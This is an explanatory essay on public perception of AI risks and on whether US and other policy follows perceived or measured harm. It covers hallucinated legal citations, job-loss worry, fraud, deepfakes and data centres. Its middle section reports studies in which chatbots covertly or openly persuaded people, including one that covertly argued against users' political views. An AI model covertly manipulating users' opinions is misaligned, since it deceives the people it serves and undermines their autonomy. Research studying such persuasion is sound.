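The evidence on lawyers' confidence in AI comes mostly from lawyers whom courts caught submitting AI errors. Pfefferkorn found that in many cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could produce false results. But lawyers who face punishment have a reason to say they didn't know, and those who weren't caught may have been better informed or just luckier.

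Some of that misplaced confidence came from marketing. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of invented material, but researchers, including several of Pfefferkorn's Stanford colleagues, found errors in every tool they tested. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that puts the error rates at 17% to 33%. Newer tools may do better, but they still make errors. Of the 117 US cases where records name the lawyer's AI tool, about half involved ChatGPT and 30 to 40 involved a product sold to lawyers. In April 2026 a US appeals court warned that the risk remains even when "trusted legal technology providers" sponsor the tools.

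Checking with AI does not necessarily help either. In one Indiana case, a man without a lawyer got the court's permission to file an index verifying his citations, and the index contained more invented material. Professionals have also relied too much on AI. A German court reduced an expert's fee to zero because the report appeared to be largely written by AI without disclosure, and Colombia's supreme court quashed an order because a judge had relied on false quotations.

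The usual penalty for a lawyer who cites invented cases is modest. Among the 158 US cases involving a lawyer in which Vaquill found a dollar figure, the median penalty was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of 587 cases. The harm to a client can be greater, since the invented cases may weaken a criminal defence or a parent's fight to keep a child.

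People who represent themselves in court have the least protection against their own mistakes. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* points out that lawyers' professional rules do not apply to them. Some courts ban AI in filings, while others require filers to certify that they have checked their documents. People who cannot afford a lawyer may also have no paid legal database to check their filings against.

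Researchers could find out who makes these errors most often by drawing random samples of court filings from large firms, small practices and people without a lawyer, and looking up every citation. This would also show what share of the invented cases each court had noticed.

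## Why people misjudge their own risk

People both overestimate and underestimate their risks from AI. US workers on average rate their chance of losing their jobs to AI higher than recent layoffs would suggest. Young adults are more confident than older adults that they can recognise fraud, yet in some surveys they lose money to it more often. Overconfidence could explain the second pattern but not the first. Psychologists and economists have proposed several causes, but none fits all six comparisons.

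### Worse for others than for oneself

People often rate a danger as larger for others, or for society, than for themselves. In a survey by the pollster YouGov and Udemy, 72% of US respondents feared AI's effect on the economy and 47% feared for their own jobs. The UK figures were 70% and 39%, according to Digital Watch's *Most workers see AI risk but not for themselves*. Udemy sells online courses, so it benefits when people feel they should retrain. "The economy" covers prices and other people's wages as well as jobs, so part of the gap may come from the broader question.

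Anthropic's Economic Index Survey came closer to comparing like with like. Only a tenth of Claude users thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put the chance for a junior colleague above 60%. Even if everybody else had answered zero, the average estimate for juniors would be at least 20%, which is above the usual yearly rate of job loss from all causes. Evidence of harm to young workers gives respondents some reason to worry most about juniors, but it doesn't come close to supporting a 60% chance of job loss within a year.

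People can worry more about society than about themselves without misjudging either risk. Suppose 20 workers in a town of 100 each face a 40% chance of losing their jobs to AI, and the other 80 each face a 2.5% chance. The town should expect ten job losses (20 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.025). All 100 workers have reason to worry about these losses, because the shops and services they use will suffer, but 80 of them are right to think their own risk is below the 10% average. A poll might therefore find that everyone worries about job losses in the town but only a fifth worry about losing their own job.

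People's average probability estimates can reveal an error that the share of people who are worried can't. Suppose 100 workers face an average risk of 10%. If they all judged correctly, their estimates of their own risk would average 10%, and so would their estimates of the average worker's risk. If the first average were 5% and the second 10%, the workers would have to be wrong about themselves or about others.

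Heß and Miano (2026) surveyed 4,506 full-time workers in Germany for *Worker Beliefs about Occupational Mobility*. They asked what share of tasks machines or AI could do in the worker's own occupation and in four others the worker could realistically move to, then compared the answers with a benchmark from expert assessments.

| Occupation | Workers' average estimate | Expert benchmark | Underestimate |
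|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 28% | 55% | 27 points |
| The four alternatives | 38% | 54% | 16 points |

Experts thought the two groups of jobs were about equally open to automation, but workers rated other people's jobs ten points higher than their own. Heß and Miano suggest that workers reason more objectively when their own jobs are not at stake. Workers may also know about parts of their own jobs that a task list leaves out, such as calming an angry customer, and overlook similar parts of jobs they have never done. In that case, their view of their own job would be the more accurate one.

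These workers also had little idea of how their occupations compared with others. When the experts' figure for an occupation was ten points higher, its workers' estimates were only about one point higher. This link is much weaker than the one between worry and exposure in the US surveys, perhaps because the German benchmark covers all automation, not just language models.

Workers can underestimate how much of their job AI could do and still overestimate their risk of losing it. Someone may think that AI could do only a quarter of the job, yet fear that an employer will use it as a reason to cut staff. The personal-societal gap therefore can't explain why US workers' average estimate of their own risk looks too high, though it fits how few of them say they worry about their own jobs.

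In *What is Work For?*, UK and US workers rated AI as worse for society than for themselves, but workers in Denmark and especially India rated it as worse for themselves. The comparison is loose because the two ratings average different questions. The personal rating includes the chance that AI will significantly change the worker's job, which some might welcome, and the societal rating includes AI's effect on national politics. Still, some workers expect to lose while others gain. Among those who thought AI would replace their own job, about half of the workers who valued work mainly for its purpose, company or status expected AI to have a positive effect on the amount of work in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for pay.

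### Who thinks they can be persuaded

Many people also believe that messages sway others more than themselves, which communication researchers call the third-person effect. Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, surveyed about 300 people in the UK and 300 in the US on why they worried about misinformation. In both countries, the strongest predictor of worry was the belief that other people were easier to fool than they were, according to PsyPost's *Misinformation alarmism taps into the tendency to view other people as gullible* (2023). Someone can therefore be very worried about misinformation without feeling at risk from it.

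In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) compared people's beliefs about ChatGPT's influence with their behaviour. They gave participants moral advice from ChatGPT, which did not consistently favour one side, and then asked for their own judgement. Participants tended to adopt whichever side the advice took, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% believed that the advice would not influence them, and 67% believed that it would not influence other people, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think*. Participants underestimated the influence on both, but judged others a little more accurately than themselves.

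Other research finds a smaller gap. Fu and Li (2026), in *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, report that their 726 respondents recognised that AI-generated misinformation could easily influence them too. Kazun (2026) argues that survey questions about "others" are hard to interpret because some respondents think of the young, some of the elderly and some of people in small towns. Respondents who agree about the risks may therefore give different answers.

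Many people who are confident that a chatbot could not change their mind are wrong. In experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human.

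Chatbots seldom get the chance to change people's political views in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot platform and gave 3,160 US voters a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy. Support moved by an estimated 1 percentage point in the first group, too little to distinguish from zero, and by 21 points in the second.

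The topic never came up for 40% of the people in the covert group, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about economics. This explains only part of the difference in persuasion between the covert and open conversations. On the researchers' full opinion scale, the covert arguments moved the average person by 0.034 standard deviations. If they had no effect on people who never saw them, they moved the other 60% by about 0.057 (0.034 / 0.6), less than a sixth of the open conversation's 0.36. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

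People can be vulnerable to persuasion but have little exposure to it. A voter who expects that no chatbot will change their politics this year is probably right, because people seldom argue about politics with chatbots. The voter may well credit their own judgement instead.

Victims of fraud are in a worse position, because the fraudster chooses the subject and keeps the conversation going. Their situation resembles the open conversation more than the covert one. Unlike changing an opinion, however, sending money has a cost. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, so the size of an opinion shift is a poor guide to how many people would pay. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising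 real donations to a charity.

The belief that others are easier to fool is the explanation that best fits the comparison of fraud among younger and older adults. Most Americans, young and old, expect older people to fall for online scams, but in most surveys younger adults lose money at least as often.

People also have trouble judging how well they resist AI's influence. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant said they remained in control, even as it shaped which ideas they wrote about. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a role-playing exercise in which people acted out how developers train a language model. The exercise made participants harder for AI to persuade, but their self-rated AI literacy did not explain the improvement. Polls that ask people how well they understand AI may therefore reveal little about how easily it could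 sway them.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and the news

In the 1970s and 1980s the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues had people rate hazards on qualities such as whether the danger is voluntary, controllable, new or catastrophic. Two groups of qualities, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the differences. Dreaded hazards feel uncontrollable, involuntary and possibly catastrophic, and unfamiliar ones are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Laypeople's risk ratings rose mainly with dread, whereas experts' ratings tracked annual deaths. Members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

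Sexual deepfakes of pupils have several qualities that produce dread. The victim doesn't choose the risk, can't control who sees the image and may never know whether every copy has been deleted. Dread would explain why two-thirds of US teenagers worry about a harm that about one in twenty reports experiencing. Their worry isn't necessarily a mistake, because these qualities make the harm worse in ways that a count of cases doesn't measure.

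Fear seems to draw people's attention to the wrong kinds of fraud. A call in a grandchild's cloned voice begging for help is frightening, but victims lose far more to investment scams, which usually begin with an attractive offer.

Unfamiliarity with AI is a weaker explanation for worry. US workers who use AI on the job rate their own risk higher than those who don't, and across countries, having heard more about AI was not reliably associated with less worry.

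Some worry about AI may have little to do with AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 5,255 US adults from a Pew survey into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI risk. The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious its members thought the dangers of driving were in their community. This supports a theory that people's views of separate risks express a broader worldview. If the theory is right, one worker may fear for their job more than a colleague does without knowing more about the risk. The theory is less useful for explaining why whole groups differ in worry, unless their worldviews differ too.

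News coverage could magnify all of this, since people tend to think an event is more common if they can easily recall examples. Newspapers report it when a company blames AI for 4,000 job cuts, but not when an office of 40 people keeps its staff. In Altay and Acerbi's second pair of surveys, people who thought misinformation more dangerous were also more willing to like and share alarmist headlines about it, so those who are already worried may help to worry others. This correlation between attitudes and stated intentions can't show that headlines raised anyone's estimate of their own risk. The explanation fits the workers' high average estimate and US concern about older scam victims, but it fits badly with small businesses, many of which rate cyber security a low priority despite years of publicity about attacks.

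### Experts as a yardstick

The gap between public and expert opinion is one possible measure of public error. In April 2025 Pew compared US adults with about 1,000 US-based AI experts. It found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The two groups were closer on jobs, where 39% of experts and 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs.

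Experts may be better informed, but their circumstances also differ. Most people who work in AI have gained from it, so they have as much reason to be optimistic as a translator has to be pessimistic. The questions are also about the country as a whole. An expert who expects AI to create as many jobs as it destroys could agree with a secretary who expects to lose their own job.

Experts have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress, though AI experts came closer than superforecasters and the general public. The public's greater pessimism about jobs therefore doesn't come from better forecasts of AI's abilities.

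When experts underestimate how quickly AI will progress, any comparison that treats their scores as the truth is skewed. The German benchmark comes from assessments published in 2023. If AI has since taken on more tasks than the experts allowed for, the true gap between workers' estimates and what machines can do is wider than 27 points. Records of layoffs, losses or court decisions, where they exist, are a better measure than expert opinion, even though they are incomplete.

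### Feedback that comes late or never

People learn to judge a risk by seeing how their guesses turn out, and most AI harms give them little chance to do so. A worker who estimates a 20% chance of losing their job in the next two years has to wait two years and then sees only one outcome. With fraud, deepfakes and cyber attacks, people often get no feedback, because a successful fake goes unnoticed.

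People can become overconfident about spotting fake images because they don't find out about the ones they miss. Suppose someone sees 20 fake images in a year and recognises the ten that have misshapen hands or garbled lettering. As far as they know, they caught every fake, though their true rate is 50%. The next year, image generators make fewer such mistakes, and only four of the 20 fakes the person sees have a visible flaw. They again believe they caught every fake, so they keep relying on visible flaws, though their true rate has fallen to 20%.

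Kazun found a related pattern with fake news. People less engaged with the news reported seeing it less often than heavy news readers did, and considered themselves less vulnerable as a result. The reasoning is sound, but they could count only the fake stories they recognised, so they may have seen more than they reported.

Visibility also affects what people know about AI failures. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 US participants short scenarios, based on reported incidents, in which an imaginary chatbot went wrong in everyday use. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that began earlier, such as developers collecting or using data improperly. Li and colleagues also describe earlier research, which found that people knew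 image generators could threaten jobs but were "oblivious of the potential personal risks" to users, such as legal trouble over copyright. The press reports on artists losing commissions, but users who publish a picture too close to somebody else's find out only if the owner complains.

Missing feedback helps explain why people misjudge their risk when perpetrators hide or victims keep quiet. A head teacher hears about few deepfakes because most targets don't tell the school, and a small firm without monitoring software may have no record of a break-in even if one has happened. Lawyers who cited invented cases had no warning until a judge or an opponent looked up the cases. Missing feedback explains less about the differences between countries, where people disagree mostly about the future.

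### Telling people their risk

If people misjudge their risk because they lack information, giving it to them should change their beliefs and perhaps their behavior. Researchers test this with information experiments, in which they give facts to randomly chosen respondents and compare their answers with those of the other respondents.

Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) told randomly chosen respondents in Germany how automatable their occupations were. Respondents had on average underestimated this, especially those in the most automatable jobs. The information made them more concerned about their professional future, and it raised willingness to take further training by five percentage points among those in highly automatable occupations.

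Heß and Miano tested several kinds of information and surveyed the same people again later. In late 2024 they gave each worker in the treated groups facts about two similar occupations with higher typical pay. One group learned about pay and how easy it was to find work, and another learned whether they would need training or a licence. A third group read about the growing risk of displacement and saw the share of automatable tasks in their own occupation and in the two alternatives. Two more groups received the risk information along with one of the other kinds. All workers then estimated the chance that they would look for a job in the suggested occupations within 12 months. Those who received no information put it at about 14%.

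| Information received | Change straight after (points) | Change nine months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and ease of finding work | +3.4 | +1.8 (not significant) |
| Training and licences | +3.4 | +3.2 |
| Displacement risk | +4.8 | +8.1 |
| Displacement risk, with pay and ease of finding work | +5.1 | +7.4 |
| Displacement risk, with training and licences | +4.5 | +0.7 |

The last two rows add the separate effects of the two kinds of information to the estimated interaction between them. Workers who had underestimated their own occupation's automation potential reacted strongly to the risk information. Heß and Miano conclude that this information changed beliefs instead of merely reminding people to worry. But hardly anyone had overestimated the potential, so the experiment can't show how that group reacts. The researchers also didn't ask about automation again after giving workers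 the information. The nearest measure is how likely workers thought they were to earn more in the alternative jobs, which rose slightly.

The rise from 4.8 to 8.1 points may be due to chance rather than the warning growing stronger with time. Only 218 people received the risk information alone, and about 38% of the whole sample answered the second survey, so the later figure is probably based on about 80 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 13 points, which includes the original effect. In the group that received the same warning along with facts about training, almost no effect remained after nine months. If the warning's effect had lasted, it should have appeared in that group too.

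Stated intentions are also weaker evidence than job moves. Heß and Miano linked the answers to official employment records, so they can eventually check who changed occupation, but their results so far cover only what workers said they would do. The information didn't significantly change how likely workers were to look for another job in their current occupation, so it had not simply made them keener to change jobs in general.

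The kind of information people receive matters as well as the amount. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, telling people that their adviser was a chatbot did not protect them from its influence. However, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced persuasion. People who see only an "AI" label have to work out what the system is for, while those told of its intent have a reason to look for flaws in its argument.

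Clerical workers may benefit most from a more accurate view of their prospects after a layoff. German workers in commercial and administrative jobs underestimated their own occupation's automation potential by less than managers did, but they were more pessimistic than managers about how changing occupation would affect their pay and more likely to believe wrongly that they would need retraining. Across all occupations, workers expected the suggested moves to leave their pay about the same, while people who had made such moves gained about 6%. This suggests that workers are too pessimistic about recovering from a layoff, but the 6% figure may overstate what they would gain. People who change occupation by choice tend to do so because the new job pays better, and average gains across occupations were 8% for all moves but only 2% for moves that followed unemployment. The sample also included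 no one older than about 50, so it leaves out the older secretaries whose chances of finding comparable work are poorest.

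## Whether policy follows perceived or measured risk

Governments cannot act on every AI harm at once. They can start with the harms people fear most, or with those that do the most damage by the best available estimate. US officials faced this choice over pollution in the 1980s and found that their priorities matched public fears more closely than estimated damage. The pattern is less clear with AI. People worry about both sexual deepfakes and job loss, but US lawmakers have acted quickly on deepfakes and done little about job loss.

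### What the EPA found in 1987

In 1986 Lee Thomas, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked about 75 of its managers and experts to compare the risks from 31 environmental problems. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illnesses, damage to nature, and welfare effects such as damage to materials. Writing in EPA Journal (1987), the agency's magazine, group member Frederick Allen compared the results with polls from 1984 to 1986.

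| Problem | EPA staff | Public (rank out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor air pollution | High to medium risk | High (4th) |
| Chemical waste sites | Medium to low risk | High (1st) |
| Chemical plant accidents | Medium to low risk | High (3rd) |
| Indoor air pollution | High risk to health | Low (10th) |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High risk to health | Low (11th) |
| Global warming | High risk to nature and welfare | Low (15th) |

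The group's report, *Unfinished Business*, concluded that the EPA's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks", as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Comparative Risk*. The agency's Science Advisory Board later reached the same conclusion about its funding, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

Allen explained the gap partly by how many people are exposed to each hazard. A chemical waste site can be very dangerous to its neighbours, but few people live next to one, whereas nearly everybody breathes indoor air. Poll respondents partly recognised this. In an early example of the personal-societal gap, 76% called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their own health.

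The staff's rankings estimated the risk that remained under existing controls, so they were not a neutral measure of where money should go. *Unfinished Business* noted that some problems may have ranked low because the agency was already working on them. If a government spends heavily on inspecting dams and no dam fails, a ranking by recent deaths would make the inspections look wasteful. The rankings were also expert judgements, and the group left out whether people choose a risk, can control it or are used to it.

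### How a fear can feed itself

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explained how public alarm about a small danger can grow until governments act on it. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, so each person who voices a fear makes the danger seem more likely to others. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade. Some people join in because they take others' worry as evidence of danger, while others privately doubt the danger but keep quiet to avoid disapproval.

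Suppose a town council asks ten parents in turn whether a new homework chatbot is dangerous. The first two have read the same alarming news story and say yes. The next four know nothing about the chatbot, but they assume the first two have good reasons and say yes. The last four think it is harmless, but three of them say yes to avoid seeming careless. Nine of the ten parents have now called the chatbot dangerous because of one news story. If the local paper reports the result, the next ten parents will find the danger even easier to imagine.

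Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that developers built around an old chemical dump. After the canal overflowed in 1976, frightening stories spread through the local press, and a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised protests that reached national television. President Carter declared an emergency in 1978. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites, and by 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. But an EPA study of 6,000 samples in 1982 found no evidence of environmental contamination at Love Canal, and Kuran and Sunstein argue that nobody has proved the site ever posed a significant risk.

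Kuran and Sunstein picked their cases to illustrate harmful cascades, so the cases can't show how often cascades mislead. A belief that spreads through a cascade may be true, and they accept that campaigns to spread beliefs this way can do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem.

The response to sexual deepfakes may be an AI example of a cascade. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes a single incident that led parents to organise and attracted national reporting. New Jersey made deceptive deepfakes a crime in April 2025, and Congress passed the Take It Down Act soon afterwards. A striking event, determined campaigners and heavy coverage are typical of a cascade. But surveys suggest that about one US teenager in twenty has been a target, so the alarm was not based only on one incident.

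### Counting laws by harm

If policy follows perceived risk, laws should cluster around the harms people fear. Researchers have begun to count AI laws by harm. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses 684 proposed and enacted US federal documents from AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policy documents kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A language model had scored each document on whether it mentioned each of 24 risks and whether it described specific measures against them.

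| Harm | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| AI that performs unreliably | 261 | 71 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Loss of value of human work and creativity | 16 | 0 |

The fraud figure is uncertain because Hung and colleagues swapped the definitions of fraud and cyberattacks. If the mix-up also affected the counts, 112 documents mention fraud, not 160. Either way, at least three times as many documents mention fraud as mention inequality and worse jobs.

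Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, also found that 21 AI laws and frameworks left economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. Franklin scored them from 0 to 3 on how well they dealt with each of 29 risks, and the average was 0.64. Because one person did the scoring, individual scores may be idiosyncratic. By contrast, according to *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), labour-market disruption is one of the main safety concerns in African governments' AI policies, along with disinformation, privacy, bias and cybersecurity.

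These counts can be compared with incident records. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts reports from the AI Incident Database by type of harm. It attributes 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those in 2025, to malicious actors. Of the 426 incidents in that group, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Another view of the tracker shows that incidents of socioeconomic and environmental harm never exceeded three a year. Lawmakers therefore appear to write about roughly the harms that happen and to neglect rare ones.

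That agreement is limited evidence that policy follows measured risk, because heavy press coverage of a harm may raise both the count of incidents and the count of laws, whatever the true amount of harm. The AI Incident Database is built from news coverage, as Booth (2026) explains in TIME, and lawmakers read the news too. The database also misses harms that never take the form of an incident. A journalist can report that a fraudster cloned a voice, but an insurer hiring 40 fewer clerks over three years involves no such event. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) urges policymakers to correct for viral but minor cases, but the absence of slow harms that produce no news story may distort the counts more.

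The categories are also broad. "Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation" includes making humiliating or sexual images of someone, so a deepfake of a pupil and a fake investment club are counted together. Counts by category therefore can't show whether lawmakers care more about one than the other.

Hung and colleagues instead used the opinions of 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable each sector of the economy was to each risk. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. For example, if experts rate a sector 5 out of 5 for fraud and 20% of documents on fraud mention it, the gap is 0.8 (1 − 0.2). Finance and insurance had the largest gap, and public administration had one of the smallest. The order of the gaps is informative, but their sizes mean little, because a sector with the top rating would have a gap of zero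 only if every document on that risk mentioned it.

The experts' ratings are opinions too, so they are themselves a form of perceived risk.

Counts of documents also have limits whichever measure of risk they are compared with. AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, such as the banking laws that a bank using AI must obey. A minor clause counts as much as a major executive order, and a detailed rule may achieve nothing. The language model was checked against human reviewers on only six documents, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Subdomain* page warns that such a model tends to credit documents with covering risks that they barely touch. The counts are good evidence of what officials write about when they write about AI, but weak evidence of how well people are protected.

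### Sexual deepfakes

We can test this more closely with four policies by comparing how worried people were, how much harm researchers had measured and what governments did.

Two-thirds of US teenagers worry that somebody will make a sexual deepfake of them, and lawmakers responded quickly. The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images, and copies of them, within 48 hours of a victim's request, according to a Federal Trade Commission notice in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) calls the act the only major federal law that squarely addresses AI.

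States had already adopted 64 deepfake laws in 2025 by 10 July, 42 of them on sexual deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025). MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 67 deepfake laws among the 144 AI laws that states enacted in the full year.

Later laws go further. Minnesota's 2026 law applies mainly to the apps that make the images, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block it. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, has no sympathy for such apps but thinks the ban is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. When legislators act quickly on a frightening subject, they risk drafting a law badly, and a court may then strike it down and leave victims without its protection.

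Worry and measured harm were both substantial here, so we can't tell from this case which one moved lawmakers. The form of the response does seem to reflect outrage, since penalties and removal begin only after somebody reports an image, and most targets never tell their school. The duty to remove images also does little about pictures that pupils send directly from phone to phone. Schools' support for victims, which would encourage them to speak up, has grown much more slowly.

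### Fraud

Fraud worries more people and costs them far more, though only a small part of the losses is linked to AI in complaints. In the United States, 82% of adults say the government does too little about fraud.

The federal response specific to AI has been modest by comparison. In September 2026, the FTC asked for public comments on whether to update its rule against impersonating businesses and government, or otherwise act against advertising systems that help such scams spread, Newsroom America reports. It had sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May, but those were about the Take It Down Act.

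Lawmakers can reasonably argue that fraud is already illegal whatever tools the fraudster uses. AEI's *More than 1000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* finds that state consumer-protection measures mostly build on existing rules against unfair or deceptive practices. That makes sense if there is a gap in the law, but it doesn't help much if the problem is that fraudsters are hard to find. In that case, the useful measures are those that require banks to stop payments or platforms to remove advertisements before victims lose money. Yet only 20% of the federal documents that discuss AI fraud mention the finance sector.

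### Data centres

Opposition to data centres was the clearest public verdict on AI in 2026. On 3 November, voters sided against them in nearly every local ballot measure. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists opponents' main complaints as electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution. The results don't measure national opinion, because places tend to hold such votes only after somebody has proposed a data centre or organised against one.

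National records can't show whether the voters were right, because neither the incident databases nor the federal documents contain much on environmental harm. Even a national total would be the wrong measure, since the harm falls on particular places and depends on local rules.

A data centre's effect on household electricity bills depends partly on its contract with the utility. Suppose a utility spends $400 million on power lines and generators for one data centre and plans to recover the money over 20 years. If the data centre closes after five, $300 million remains unpaid, and spreading that over 200,000 households would cost each $1,500. If the contract makes the data centre liable for the remainder, the households pay none of it. Oklahoma's Data Center Customer Ratepayer Protection Act of 2026 aims to reduce this risk by making large customers cover costs that would otherwise go unrecovered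 when they leave. The risks to water and air that neighbours complain about also depend on details such as where the cooling water comes from and whether the site burns gas to generate its own power.

State lawmakers acted before the vote. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 28 state laws on data centres by 1 July, some of which protect other electricity customers. Idaho limited where data centres can buy cooling water, and dozens of cities paused construction. Other states introduced audits or disclosure of what the sites use, which makes it possible to measure the risk people perceive. A town can ban data centres without measuring that risk.

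Brennen also suggests that states may have moved to child safety and data centres partly because those subjects were the safest legally, a reason that has little to do with either perceived or measured risk. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge burdensome state AI laws, but named both subjects among those that states could still regulate.

### Help for displaced workers

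Worry and new policy are furthest apart on job loss. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that 69% of UK workers worry about the economic impact of AI job losses and 38% worry about their own job. Among the public, 53% want the government to guarantee retraining for workers displaced by AI, and the same share want to fund it with a tax on companies that replace workers with AI.

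Measured harm is small or disputed so far, which gives governments one reason to wait. Layoff data show no large effect, though the evidence on young workers is more worrying. In the King's College London survey, 22% of UK employers said they had already cut jobs or reduced hiring because of AI. This is a share of employers, so it doesn't show how many people lost work, and some employers may overstate AI's role.

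New support for workers is scarce. Few of the federal documents discuss job quality in detail, and the main trends Brennen found in state laws in 2026 do not include help for displaced workers. Those trends concern chatbots, children, consumers, data centres and the most powerful AI models.

These counts give no evidence of a programme designed for clerical workers. Thirty-six federal documents mention administrative and support services, and none covers the sector in detail. But that sector consists of firms that sell office services to others. Many secretaries work for hospitals, universities and state governments, which belong to other sectors, so a count by industry can't show whether policy reaches them. A secretary who loses a job can still claim unemployment insurance, like other workers, but it replaces only part of a wage for a limited time.

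The retraining that the British public favours would do least for older secretaries, who have few working years left to benefit from it. A programme could therefore spend heavily on exposed workers without helping those who would find it hardest to recover from their losses.

### Neither fear nor harm predicts the response

| Policy area | Public worry | Measured harm | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|
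| Sexual deepfakes | High, especially among teenagers | About one US teenager in 20 reports being a target | Strong: a federal law and dozens of state laws |
| Fraud | High, and 82% want more action | Large losses overall, with AI's share uncertain | Modest: mostly existing law, with an FTC rule under review |
| Data centres | High where voters had a say | Local, with little national data | Strong in some places: 28 state laws, city bans and pauses |
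| Displaced workers | High for society, lower for one's own job | Small or disputed so far | Weak: few documents in detail |

Policy seems to follow how easy it is to act more than it follows worry or measured harm. If it followed worry, displaced workers would have more help, and if it followed measured harm, fraud would have produced more new rules than deepfakes. A ban on deepfakes targets an obvious wrongdoer and costs the government little, and a town can refuse a building permit. Retraining costs public money, and job losses have no single culprit. Allen noticed something similar in 1987, when he listed an identifiable "scapegoat" among the reasons people feared waste sites more than indoor air pollution. Four cases are too few to establish this explanation, and lawmakers may yet act on jobs if layoffs rise.

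*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited public comments on AI risk. Few people took part, and policymakers did not appear responsive to those who did. Public concern may influence policy more through elections and news coverage than through official consultations.

### Whether governments should follow public fear

Some legal scholars regard policy that follows public fear as a failure. Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, proposed in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that a small group of expert civil servants should set priorities across agencies, so that the same money would save more lives. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, argued that sensible law "will follow statistical evidence, not ordinary people". Kuran and Sunstein's proposed reforms include better protection of officials from sudden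 public demands, cost-benefit analysis, peer review of the science behind rules, and a public website with reliable information on risks.

The case for following measured risk rests on limited budgets. Suppose a state has $10 million to spend, and a programme against a feared harm would prevent 100 injuries while one against a harm people worry about less would prevent 1,000. Funding the first would result in 900 more injuries than funding the second. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What*, adds that precautions create new hazards. If a town rejects a data centre, it may be built in another town with a dirtier power supply or weaker rules.

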